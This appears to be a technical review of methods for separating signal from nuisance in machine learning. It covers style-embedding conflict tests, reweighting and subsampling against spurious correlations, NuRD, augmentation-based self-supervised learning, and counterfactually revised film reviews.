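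The result for contractions shows how much the score depends on the size of the edit. The same model matched contractions correctly in 99% of STEL items but scored 0.04 in the conflict test. A sentence with "did not" in place of "didn't" shares nearly all its words with the anchor, while the candidate with the right style may share none, so a representation would have to weight contractions very heavily to pass.

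### StyleDistance

Reddit conversations control content only roughly. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows a training example in which the anchor and the other post by the same author both praise a Spider-Man game, while the third post is about something else. A model can reduce its loss on this example by matching content.

They instead had GPT-4 write the pairs. They listed 40 features of style, including active voice, long words, politeness and emoji. For each feature, GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences that say nearly the same thing, one with the feature and the other with less or none of it. The prompts varied the topic, length, tense and point of view to make the pairs more diverse. Human annotators agreed with the intended style labels 92% of the time.

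The pairs supply triplets for training. The anchor a and the positive p both have the feature but come from different pairs, so their content differs. The negative n lacks the feature. In half of the triplets it is the paraphrase of the anchor, and in the other half it is the paraphrase of the positive. For active voice, the anchor might be about a leather bag and the positive about tropical diseases, both in the active, with the sentence about the bag in the passive as the negative. Training minimises the sum over all triplets of

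max(0, ‖r(a) − r(p)‖² − ‖r(a) − r(n)‖² + 0.1).

A triplet stops contributing once the squared distance from the anchor to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by 0.1.

The two-coordinate representation shows how each half of the triplets affects training. Let s be the style and z the content, again with values of 1 or −1. If the negative paraphrases the anchor, the triplet is a conflict test, and its loss is max(0, 4v² − 4u² + 0.1). Reducing this loss increases the weight of style and decreases the weight of content. If the negative paraphrases the positive, the content terms cancel and the loss is max(0, 0.1 − 4u²), so reducing it only increases the weight of style. The loss is zero for every triplet once u² exceeds v² by 0.025, so a model can reach zero loss and still represent content.

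Patel and colleagues trained one version of RoBERTa on the synthetic triplets alone and another on equal parts of synthetic triplets and the same-conversation examples from Reddit. They compared both with the 2022 embeddings on natural sentences from STEL-or-Content, with emoji as a fifth dimension:

| Dimension | 2022 embeddings | StyleDistance, mixed data | StyleDistance, synthetic only |
|---|---|---|---|
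| Formality | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Complexity | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Digits for letters | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Contractions | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Emoji | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Average over dimensions | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The 0.22 for the 2022 embeddings and the earlier figure of 0.42 describe the same method but average its results differently. Wegmann and colleagues averaged over items, 89% of which test formality or complexity, while Patel and colleagues gave every dimension the same weight. Averaged over the items of the four original dimensions, the three models' scores are about 0.43, 0.45 and 0.47. StyleDistance mainly improved scores on small edits, such as contractions, and made little difference to those on formality and complexity. Formality is still the only dimension on which any of the models does better than chance.

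The training also carried over partly to features it did not include. When Patel and colleagues left out the synthetic examples for the five tested dimensions, the average score of the synthetic-only version fell from 0.31 to 0.22. It fell to 0.18 when they also left out related features. Untrained RoBERTa scored 0.05, so about half of the improvement remained. Scores varied widely between dimensions, however. Without any related training data, the model still scored 0.49 on formality but only 0.02 on contractions.

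### Later comparisons

*STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026) compared 40 models on a benchmark of 96 datasets. On eleven conflict tests of this kind, the synthetic-only version of StyleDistance scored 46.1 out of 100, the mixed version 44.2 and the 2022 embeddings 32.3. The StyleDistance models had trained on two of the eleven datasets. Without those two, the lead over the 2022 embeddings shrinks to about 2 points.

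GPT-2 XL, a language model with no training on style, scored 29.1 on the same tests, close to the 2022 embeddings. But it was much worse than those embeddings at recognising authors and dialects, so its score probably doesn't reflect a good representation of style. A representation that carries little usable information about either style or content can do fairly well on a conflict test, as random vectors would.

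LUAR was trained to recognise authors without any control for content, and the version that finds authors best scored only about 11 on the conflict tests. Yet LUAR outperformed all the other models at finding texts by the same author in a large collection, scoring 77.6 out of 100, compared with 49.6 for StyleDistance and 45.9 for the 2022 embeddings. Topic is legitimate evidence of authorship in such a collection, so a representation that discards it will find fewer authors.

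The benchmark also includes pairs of passages for authorship verification at several levels of difficulty. Topic helps to identify the author in the easy pairs, but not in the hard ones. The AUROCs were:

| Model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 (represents meaning) | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| LUAR | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| StyleDistance, mixed data | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 2022 embeddings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

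A general-purpose model of meaning did as well as LUAR on the easy pairs but worse than chance on the hard ones, so a high score on the easy pairs is little evidence that a model represents style. The 2022 embeddings did better than StyleDistance on the hard pairs, even though they scored lower on the conflict tests. A model that is better at recognising people is therefore not guaranteed to be better at recognising formality or contractions, or vice versa.

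Other researchers have varied the correlation between style and content directly. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained classifiers to identify which English translation of the Bible a passage came from. The translations say the same thing in different styles, passage by passage. If s is the translation and z the passage, the overlap in content is

α = 1 − I(z;s)/H(s).

At α = 0, each passage appears in only one translation, so the content determines the answer. At α = 1, every passage appears in every translation, so the content carries no information about the answer.

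With two translations, a classifier trained at α = 0 was 94.9% accurate on test data with the same overlap, but only 55.3% accurate on test data at α = 1, where guessing gives 50%. A classifier trained at α = 1 stayed between 86% and 89% on every test set. Training at α = 0.2 gave only 65.4% accuracy on the fully shared test set, and accuracy there did not match that of the classifier trained at α = 1 until the training overlap reached 0.8.

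Liu and colleagues also checked how much content remained in the representation. They froze each classifier, trained linear maps on its internal vectors and used the maps to search for the same passage in another translation. The search succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained at α = 0 and less than 10% of the time for those trained at α = 1. This fits Achille and Soatto's theory, since content is an independent nuisance at α = 1. The classifiers lost content gradually, and they lost it faster when the overlap was greater.

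Another approach uses paraphrases and needs neither a list of style features nor author labels. The survey *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift* (Wang, 2023; revised September 2026) describes a method that trains a model to reconstruct a human text from a machine paraphrase of it. A second, frozen model supplies the meaning, so the trained model should need to encode only what the paraphrase lost. This method scored 84% on STEL, and StyleDistance scored 85%. However, STEL is a sensitivity test, so this result does not show how much content the representation contains.

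### Edits that change too much

All three tests assume that the two inputs in a pair differ only in the intended component. Edits by a language model can break this assumption by leaving traces in the text. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) used the 2022 embeddings to compare 500-word passages by people with two continuations of each, the original and one by GPT-4o, which was told to keep the same style, tone and diction. The original's vector was closer to the passage's in 82% of cases, ranging from 55% for academic articles to 100% for podcast transcripts. So if a language model rewrites a text to be about a new topic "in the same style", the style is likely to change too. A good style embedding would then fail the invariance test because it correctly reflected that change.

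Traces of GPT-4's writing can also contaminate training. Patel and colleagues found occasional repetitive patterns in its sentences, which a model could learn instead of the intended features. This is less of a concern because GPT-4 wrote both sentences in each pair, so general signs of machine writing should appear in both. The version trained only on synthetic data also did well on natural sentences, which it could not have done by recognising GPT-4's patterns alone.

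A control edit can show how much of an effect comes from editing itself. It should be similar in kind and size to the real edit but change neither the signal nor the nuisance variable. Xu and colleagues used random noise as this control in their test of MMAudio.

An edit meant to remove the nuisance can damage the signal too. In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023) trained authorship models on text with all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs masked, which removed nearly half of the words. In most cases the models became only slightly worse at identifying authors, which suggests that they can use style when content is missing. But choosing one noun or adjective over another is also part of style, and the researchers acknowledge that this masking may hide some of it. They doubt that anyone can remove all of a document's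 content and keep its style.

The evidence on masking is mixed for the same reason. In one comparison that Wang's survey cites, masking common nouns barely lowered accuracy when the topics changed between training and testing (from 70.4% to 69.1%). On a collection from a single domain, it lowered accuracy from 64.8% to 50.5%. The nouns evidently helped identify authors, but the comparison cannot show whether they did so through word choice or subject matter.

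Edits meant to change only style can alter the content. Wegmann and colleagues examined 96 complexity items on which training had changed RoBERTa's answer, and found 79 of them ambiguous. In one, a commander communicates with military installations in the original sentence but exchanges with military land in the supposedly simpler version. Rivera Soto and colleagues left out six of the 21 kinds of edit in another dataset. Some of the six changed the meaning, for example by replacing words with their antonyms, and others made no consistent change in style.

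Differences of degree are another difficulty. STEL guarantees only that one sentence in a pair is more formal, for example, than its paraphrase. In a conflict item, if the anchor is only slightly informal, its more formal paraphrase may be closer to it in style than a candidate full of slang. A model that then chooses the paraphrase has judged style correctly, but the test counts its answer as wrong.

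For some components, no edit can separate signal from nuisance until the two are defined more precisely. Sarcasm is one of StyleDistance's 40 features, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that it blurs the line between style and content. Suppose someone says "lovely weather" in a storm. Changing this to "terrible weather" removes the sarcasm and keeps the intended message, but reverses the literal statement. The two remarks form a valid pair, differing only in style, if content means the intended message, but they differ in both style and content if it means the literal statement. A model that gives them different vectors is sensitive to style under the first definition, but may only be responding to content under the second. Positive sentiment, another of the 40 features, has the same problem, since Rivera Soto and colleagues note that some definitions would not count it as style.

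## Reweighting and resampling existing data

If a test with counterfactual pairs shows that a model relies on a nuisance, its developer can change the training data so that the nuisance no longer predicts the label. The easiest way needs no new examples. The developer gives rare combinations of label and nuisance, such as cows on snow, more influence on training and gives common combinations less.

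### The weight that breaks the correlation

Suppose every training example comes with its label y and its nuisance z. The developer multiplies the example's loss by

w = p(y) / p(y | z),

which is small when the nuisance makes the label likely and large when it makes the label unlikely. The training distribution factors as p(z) · p(y | z) · p(x | y, z). Multiplying by w replaces the middle factor with p(y) and leaves

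p(z) · p(y) · p(x | y, z).

Label and nuisance are independent in the weighted data, but a cow on grass looks the same as before.

In a sample of 1,000 of the noisy coloured digits, the labels are equally common and colour agrees with the label 90% of the time. The 900 images where colour agrees each get a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and the 100 exceptions each get 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each group then has a total weight of 500, so colour carries no information about the label. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time, so the best predictor on the weighted data predicts the label from shape.

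With two colours, p(y | z) can be found by counting. For a nuisance such as the border of a photograph, a network has to estimate it, and Puli and colleagues warn that deep networks tend to give inflated probabilities. If the estimate in this example were 99% instead of 90%, the exceptions would get a weight of 50 and the other images 0.505. The weighting would then reverse the correlation instead of removing it, with colour disagreeing with the label in 92% of the weighted data.

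### The cost in examples

Unequal weights make averages less reliable, because a few examples dominate them. *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) measures the loss with Kish's formula for the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

This is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would have the same variance, assuming the individual values are independent and have equal variance.

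Let a nuisance with two values agree with a balanced label at rate ρ in N examples. The weights are 1/(2ρ) for the examples that agree and 1/(2(1 − ρ)) for the exceptions. They add up to N, and their squares add up to N/(4ρ(1 − ρ)), so

n_eff = 4ρ(1 − ρ) · N.

Balanced subsampling is an alternative that uses no weights. It discards examples at random until every combination of label and nuisance is as small as the rarest one, which keeps 2(1 − ρ) · N examples. For 1,000 images, the two methods compare as follows:

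| Colour agrees with label | Effective sample size after reweighting | Images left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 360 | 200 |
| 99% | 40 | 20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The reweighted dataset has at most twice the effective size of the subsample, because both methods depend on the same few exceptions. At 99% agreement, ten exceptions supply half of the total weight, and reweighting cannot make those ten images more varied.

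At 100% agreement, neither method can work. Reweighting requires overlap, where every value of the nuisance occurs with every label, and here two of the four combinations are missing. A developer cannot detect this problem by applying Kish's formula to the existing images. Every image gets a weight of 0.5, so the computed effective size is 1,000, even though colour still determines the label.

A developer can limit the loss of effective sample size by capping the weights, but this leaves some of the correlation in place. At 99% agreement, full correction makes each exception count 99 times as much as an image whose colour agrees with its label. Capping this ratio at ten raises the effective sample size from 40 to about 600, but colour still agrees with the label in 91% of the weighted data.

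### Why networks can ignore the weights

In theory, reweighting makes better use of the data than subsampling, but with large neural networks, subsampling often works at least as well. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) explains this using the max-margin solution, which linear models approach after long training on separable data. The only constraint on this solution is that every example has a margin of at least 1, so multiplying an example's loss by 5 or 50 does not change it. In the earlier example of the cow on snow with a fence post, a model trained with reweighting would still memorise the fence post and rely on the background for everything else.

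Subsampling changes which examples constrain the solution. Suppose each photograph has its own detail that the model can memorize, all these details are the same size, and exceptions are as common as ordinary photographs. Relying on the background then makes ordinary photographs easier to fit and exceptions harder by the same amount, so the solution with the smallest norm gives the background a weight of zero.

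*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another reason, which applies when features have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. The max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a large group usually contains more of them than a small one. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, cutting all groups to the same size lowers the error in the worst group.

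These proofs cover linear models, but Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. Without early stopping or a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy in the worst group fell by 12 points on average with reweighting and by 1.5 points with subsampling.

### Training for the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, change the training objective instead of fixing the weights in advance. They call each combination of label and nuisance a group, and minimise the largest of the groups' average losses:

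min over f of max over g of (average loss of f in group g).

In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it while that group's loss is high. On the coloured digits, a predictor that follows colour is always wrong in two of the four groups, so this objective penalises it heavily, whereas training for the worst environment does not.

To test the method, Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting bird photographs from one collection onto backgrounds from another. They also used the celebrity photographs of CelebA. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group:

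| | Waterbirds, plain | Waterbirds, worst-group | CelebA, plain | CelebA, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With standard settings, the worst-group objective helped somewhat on Waterbirds and not at all on CelebA. Networks trained with either objective fitted almost every training image, including the exceptions, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the worst-group objective had little to improve. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents such a close fit, so the network makes some training errors. Plain training concentrates these errors in the rare groups, where they barely affect the average, while worst-group training spreads them more evenly but lowers average accuracy by one to three points when it stops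 early.

Even then, small groups generalise less well. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds network, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant.

### How simple balancing compares

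Youbi Idrissi and colleagues compared worst-group training with simple balancing on four datasets. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method and selected the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. These are the resulting accuracies in the worst group, in per cent:

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
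| Reweighting by label only | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Worst-group training | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Subsampling came within two points of worst-group training on average and took about a seventh of the time per pass through the data. It kept an equal number of images from each group, which left 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds (56 per group) and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA.

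MultiNLI is the exception. Only 7% of its training examples contain one of the negation words that predict contradiction, so the correlation affects a small part of the data. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that removing the correlation completely is not worth losing so many examples, and that worst-group training can correct for it more gently.

Exact balance may not be the best target either. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example. These weights improved accuracy in the worst-performing group while leaving the groups unequally weighted.

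Plain training reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds in Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, compared with 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' standard setup, which shows how much the choice of settings matters. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average rather than worst-group validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 points for subsampling and by 13 to 24 points for the other methods. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

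### When nobody has labelled the groups

Most datasets do not record the nuisance variable, and *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out that which features to distrust cannot be determined from the inputs alone. Methods that work without group labels therefore add an assumption about how the nuisance variable behaves.

The most common assumption is that an ordinary network learns the nuisance first, so the examples it gets wrong are those where the nuisance mispredicts the label. Just Train Twice (2021) trains a network briefly, adds many copies of the examples it got wrong to the dataset, and trains a second network on the result. In Youbi Idrissi and colleagues' comparison, it averaged 74.1% accuracy in the worst group, less than reweighting by label alone.

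A newer method, automatic feature reweighting, freezes the representation and retrains only the readout on held-out examples. After balancing the labels, it weights each example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigned to the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.10 gets 30 times the weight of one with p = 0.95.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of rare to common groups separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining the readout on held-out data brought significant gains only when that data was better balanced than the training set, although gains had been reported even when the two were equally imbalanced. They conclude that automatic feature reweighting and similar methods succeed mainly by balancing the groups indirectly, and that such methods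 probably can't do better than retraining with true group labels.

*Let Samples Speak* (2025) finds exceptions by their position in the representation. If the background influences the representation strongly enough, a picture of a cow on snow lies closer to the average penguin picture than to the average cow picture. When the nuisance is weaker, some classes have no such examples, and the method has to leave them out.

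Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rescale a frozen representation so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then train a linear readout on it, without looking for exceptions. When training favours small weights, a readout relies more on high-variance features, because a small weight on them is enough to change the prediction. The rescaling, called whitening, removes this advantage. It raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The method assumes that the nuisance feature has a large variance, which may not be true of the negation words in MultiNLI.

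Label errors are a problem for every method that gives exceptions more weight. Suppose that colour matches shape in 99% of images and that 1% of the labels are wrong, independently of colour. A red 7 with the wrong label looks like an exception because its colour disagrees with its recorded label. About ten of every 1,000 images are mislabelled like this and about ten are true exceptions, so half of the apparent exceptions are mistakes, and reweighting multiplies their influence by about 50. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled images. It proposes testing methods with up to 60% wrong labels in the rare groups and none elsewhere, which earlier work had overlooked.

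Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several repairs under conditions meant to resemble medical practice, with little data and a strong correlation in both the training and validation sets. They obtained group labels by clustering heat maps of the pixels that influenced a network's predictions, which worked poorly for complex features and very small groups. Choosing between models was also unreliable because the validation sets contained so few exceptions to the correlation. In a balanced validation set of 1,000 images with 99% agreement, each rare group would have five images, so a single image would change that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points.

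### Features that mix signal and nuisance

Even perfectly decorrelated data can produce a model that fails when the correlation changes. This happens if single features combine the signal and the nuisance, as in an example from Puli and colleagues. The label y is now a number with mean 0 and variance 1, and a model has to predict it from two features:

x₁ = y − z + noise with variance 1.5,
x₂ = y + z + noise with variance 0.5.

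In each source, z equals a · y plus noise with variance 0.5, and only the number a differs between sources. At a = 0, label and nuisance are independent. The best linear prediction for that source is

0.26x₁ + 0.43x₂ = 0.70y + 0.17z + noise.

Because x₂ is less noisy, it gets more weight than x₁, and part of z remains in the prediction. This does little harm while z is independent of y, since z then acts as one more source of noise. In another source, the same term can push the prediction in the wrong direction. The sum x₁ + x₂ = 2y + noise contains no z at all, and the best prediction from it is one third of the sum. The table gives the mean squared error of each predictor; always guessing the average label would give an error of 1:

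| Relation in the source | Fitted at a = 1 | Fitted on decorrelated data | Fitted on x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z ≈ y | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| z independent of y | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| z ≈ −y | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| z ≈ −4y | 3.10 | 1.21 | 0.33 |

A predictor trained on decorrelated data is more robust than one trained the ordinary way, but when z ≈ −4y it is still worse than guessing the average. Only the sum has the same error in every source.

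### Nuisance-Randomized Distillation

Puli and colleagues designed Nuisance-Randomized Distillation (NuRD) to find representations like this sum. It has two steps.

The first step, which decorrelates the data, has two versions. The reweighting version trains a network to predict the label from the nuisance alone and uses its estimate of p(y | z) to compute the weights. If this network memorised its training examples, it would give every correct label a probability of 1, so the weights would all equal p(y) and leave the correlation intact. To avoid this, Puli and colleagues split the data into five parts and compute the weights for each part with a network trained on the other four. The generative version trains a model of p(x | y, z), draws labels and nuisances independently, and generates an input for each pair.

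The second step learns a representation r(x) and a readout on the decorrelated data by maximising

average log-probability of the correct label − λ · I(y, r(x); z).

The penalty is the information that the label and the representation together carry about the nuisance. A second network, the critic, estimates it by learning to distinguish real triples of label, representation and nuisance from triples in which the nuisance comes from another example. Training alternates between improving the critic and changing r(x) to make the two kinds of triple harder to distinguish. The trained model takes only x as input, so nobody has to record the nuisance for new examples.

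When the penalty is zero, the label and representation are jointly independent of the nuisance. The first step already makes y independent of z, so the only added requirement is Veitch and colleagues' conditional independence, r(x) ⊥ z | y. A predictor based on r(x) therefore performs equally well in every source of the family. In the two-feature example, x₁ + x₂ satisfies the condition, but the linear prediction fitted on decorrelated data does not.

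Joint independence can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a good scanner shows a shadow in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, while a broken scanner shows one in half of both groups. A doctor who knows which scanner was used can use the shadow if the scanner is good and ignore it if the scanner is broken. But if a representation has the same distribution for both scanners given the diagnosis, it cannot carry any information about the diagnosis, because images from the broken scanner contain none.

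Puli and colleagues' main theory requires only a weaker condition, y ⊥ z | r(x) in the decorrelated data, which would let the representation keep the scanner type. They prove that a predictor based on such a representation is never worse than the base rate in any source in the family. They train with the stricter condition because the weaker one can leave the optimiser stuck on representations that contain only the nuisance.

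#### Results

In all three image experiments, the nuisance agreed with the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images, and guessing would be right half the time. For the coloured digits, Puli and colleagues recorded the brightest pixel as the nuisance. For Waterbirds, they used the outer border of each image instead of outlining the birds by hand. The X-rays came from two public collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. Most training images with pneumonia were from MIMIC, and most healthy ones were from CheXpert. For these, they used the border outside the lungs as the nuisance.

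| Dataset | Plain, training-like data | Plain, reversed data | Reweighted NuRD, reversed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 90% | 10% | 75% |
| Waterbirds | 91% | 66% | 83% |
| Chest X-rays | 89% | 37% | 61% |

On the digits, NuRD matched the accuracy achievable from shape alone. On Waterbirds, it closed about 70% of the gap between plain training and training on balanced backgrounds. On the X-rays, it did much better than plain training, but Puli and colleagues acknowledge that its performance is still too low for clinical use. Their images were only 32 pixels wide, and hospital data contain other nuisances that the collections do not record.

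Cropping out the border would not have achieved the same result, because the centre also contains background or traces of the scanner. Plain networks trained on the centre of the images scored 65% on reversed Waterbirds and 39% on reversed X-rays. NuRD uses the border to measure nuisances that extend across the whole image, so it can correct only for those that the border reveals.

The generative version did poorly on real images. It reached 68% on the reversed digits but only 41% on the reversed X-rays, which is below chance. On Waterbirds, classifiers trained on the generated images did no better than chance on real ones, possibly because the generative model had only about 3,500 training images.

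NuRD is also sensitive to λ. With λ = 5 instead of 1, some training runs on Waterbirds ended near 50% accuracy. After Puli and colleagues excluded runs with a high validation loss, the rest averaged 76%. They recommend the largest λ that keeps training stable across repeated runs and the validation loss clearly lower than that of a model that ignores the input.

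## Making training pairs that separate signal from nuisance

Reweighting works only if the data already include at least a few cows on snow, and it can't make those few more varied. A developer who can produce new examples can create combinations of signal and nuisance that the original data lack. The right examples depend on which correlation the developer wants to break, because each design breaks some correlations and leaves others intact.

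### Four designs

Crossing, which statisticians call a factorial design, combines every value of the signal with every value of the nuisance in equal numbers. Two animals and two backgrounds, for example, need four kinds of picture. Each additional two-valued nuisance doubles the number of combinations, so crossing a two-valued signal with 40 such nuisances would take 2⁴¹ combinations, more than two trillion.

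When there are too many nuisances to cross, a developer can draw each one at random for every example, without regard to the signal. This makes the nuisances independent of the label on average, but not exactly independent in any one dataset. In 1,000 examples with balanced labels, a random two-valued nuisance agrees with the label 50% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Out of 40 such nuisances, about two should be more than three points away from 50%.

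The other two designs edit existing examples. A signal-only pair is an example and a copy that changes only the signal, so the copy gets a new label. StyleDistance used such pairs for writing style. A nuisance-only pair is an example and a copy that changes only the nuisance, so both share a label.

Take 1,000 coloured digits without random label flips, so that shape determines the label. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of them. The thickness of the pen stroke, which nobody has recorded, agrees with the label in 80%, and it is independent of colour among digits with the same label. The table shows how often these properties agree under each design:

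| Training data | Colour and label | Thickness and label | Colour and thickness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural data | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| Shape crossed with colour | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Colour assigned at random | about 50% | 80% | about 50% |
| Natural data plus copies with a new shape | 50% | 50% | 74% |
| Natural data plus copies with a new colour | 50% | 80% | 50% |

Only the copies with a new shape break the correlation between thickness and label. Each copy keeps its original's thickness but has the opposite label, so thickness agrees with the label in 80% of the originals and 20% of the copies. These copies also break the label's correlation with every other nuisance that the edit leaves unchanged, including ones nobody has thought of. The other designs break only the label's correlation with the nuisance the developer chose to vary, so crossing could deal with thickness only if the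 developer had included it.

Signal-only pairs leave colour and thickness correlated. The correlation doesn't help a model predict the label, but it would matter to someone who later reused the representation to classify digits by thickness.

All four designs would work even if colour matched the label in every natural image, a case where reweighting fails. The hard part is making the edits. Recolouring a digit takes one line of code, but turning a 3 into an 8 without changing anything else about the handwriting is much harder.

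### Augmentation as an intervention on the nuisance

For two colours, nuisance-only pairs contain the same combinations as crossing, but they also record which images show the same digit. Training can use this information by penalising differences between the two images' representations. Much self-supervised learning, which trains representations without labels, works this way. A program randomly crops, flips or recolours each image (data augmentation), and the network learns to give two versions of the same image similar representations.

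von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out when this isolates the signal. They call the signal "content" and the nuisance "style". An unknown process m turns the two into an image, x = m(s, z), and augmentation replaces the nuisance to give x′ = m(s, z′). The two images therefore form a counterfactual pair. The nuisance may depend on the signal, as grass depends on cows. The theorem assumes that:

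- the process m is smooth and reversible, so an image determines its signal and nuisance exactly;
- signal and nuisance vary continuously, and essentially every combination of them is possible, even if some are rare;
- augmentation never changes the signal;
- every component of the nuisance has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value close to its current one.

Suppose r(x) has as many coordinates as the signal, each between 0 and 1, and training minimises

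average of ‖r(x) − r(x′)‖² − H(r(x)),

where the entropy H measures how widely the representations spread out. Then r(x) contains all the information about the signal and depends on nothing else.

The proof has three steps. First, one representation that minimizes the objective spreads the signal alone evenly over the available space. Second, any other optimal representation must therefore also fill the space evenly and never change under augmentation. If it depended on some component of the nuisance, changing that component would change r(x) in some region. Augmentation would produce such changes with positive probability, so the first term would exceed zero. Third, a smooth function that spreads the signal evenly over a space of the same dimension cannot map different signals to the same point, so it keeps all the information in the signal.

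The entropy term prevents the network from giving every image the same representation. Contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of two versions of one image together and pushes those of different images apart, approximates this objective when it compares each image with very many others.

In simulations, the representation explained 98% to 100% of the variance in the signal. It explained only 7% of the variance in the nuisance when the two were independent, but 80% when the nuisance depended on the signal. The 80% figure does not necessarily indicate a failure, since even a perfect cow detector carries information about grass when cows tend to appear on grass.

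Real augmentations fit the assumptions less well. The researchers rendered images of seven kinds of object and varied their position, rotation and lighting. When they changed these properties directly in the renderer, a linear classifier could always identify the kind of object from the representation. When they instead augmented the finished images with small crops alone, the classifier's accuracy was 0.14, no better than guessing. The representation contained almost nothing except the background's colour, which cropping doesn't change. Adding colour distortion removed that colour from the representation and raised accuracy to 1.00.

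The theorem implies that a perfectly trained representation would have kept both the object and the background colour in the first case, so training had stopped at a shortcut. Even perfect training would have kept the background, because whatever augmentation leaves unchanged counts as signal. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in choosing augmentations for medical imaging. If a representation has more coordinates than the signal, the network also fills the spare ones with nuisance, because doing so raises the entropy.

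### Reviews and sentences rewritten by people

For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to revise 2,500 film reviews, because no program can reliably reverse a review's opinion without changing anything else. The workers had to reverse the sentiment, keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. The researchers read every revision over four weeks and rejected about 2%. The training set contains 1,707 of the remaining pairs, each made to differ only in sentiment, which is the signal.

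The table gives the accuracy of BERT, and of a linear model that uses only word frequencies, on original and revised test reviews:

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (about 3,400) | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
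| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 original | 87.8% | 60.9% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| 19,000 original, 1,707 revised | 87.8% | 76.2% | 93.2% | 93.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the two training sets of about 3,400 reviews, one all originals and the other half originals and half revisions. Using the mixed set lowered each model's accuracy on original reviews by less than two points and raised the linear model's accuracy on revised reviews by 33 points. Linear models trained only on originals or only on revisions relied on words such as "romantic" and "horror". In the originals, "romantic" was associated with positive reviews and "horror" with negative ones. Editors rarely changed such words when they reversed a review's sentiment, so the revisions had the opposite associations, and in the combined data the words no longer predicted sentiment.

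The last row shows why the proportion of pairs matters. If a nuisance agrees with the label in 90% of 19,000 originals and 10% of 1,707 revisions, it still agrees in 83% of the combined data. Accordingly, the linear model was less accurate on revised reviews when trained on the combined data than when trained on equal numbers of originals and revisions, even though the combined set was six times as large.

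Training on the combined data also generally gave higher accuracy on reviews from other sources than training on 3,400 originals. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Other models nearly always improved too.

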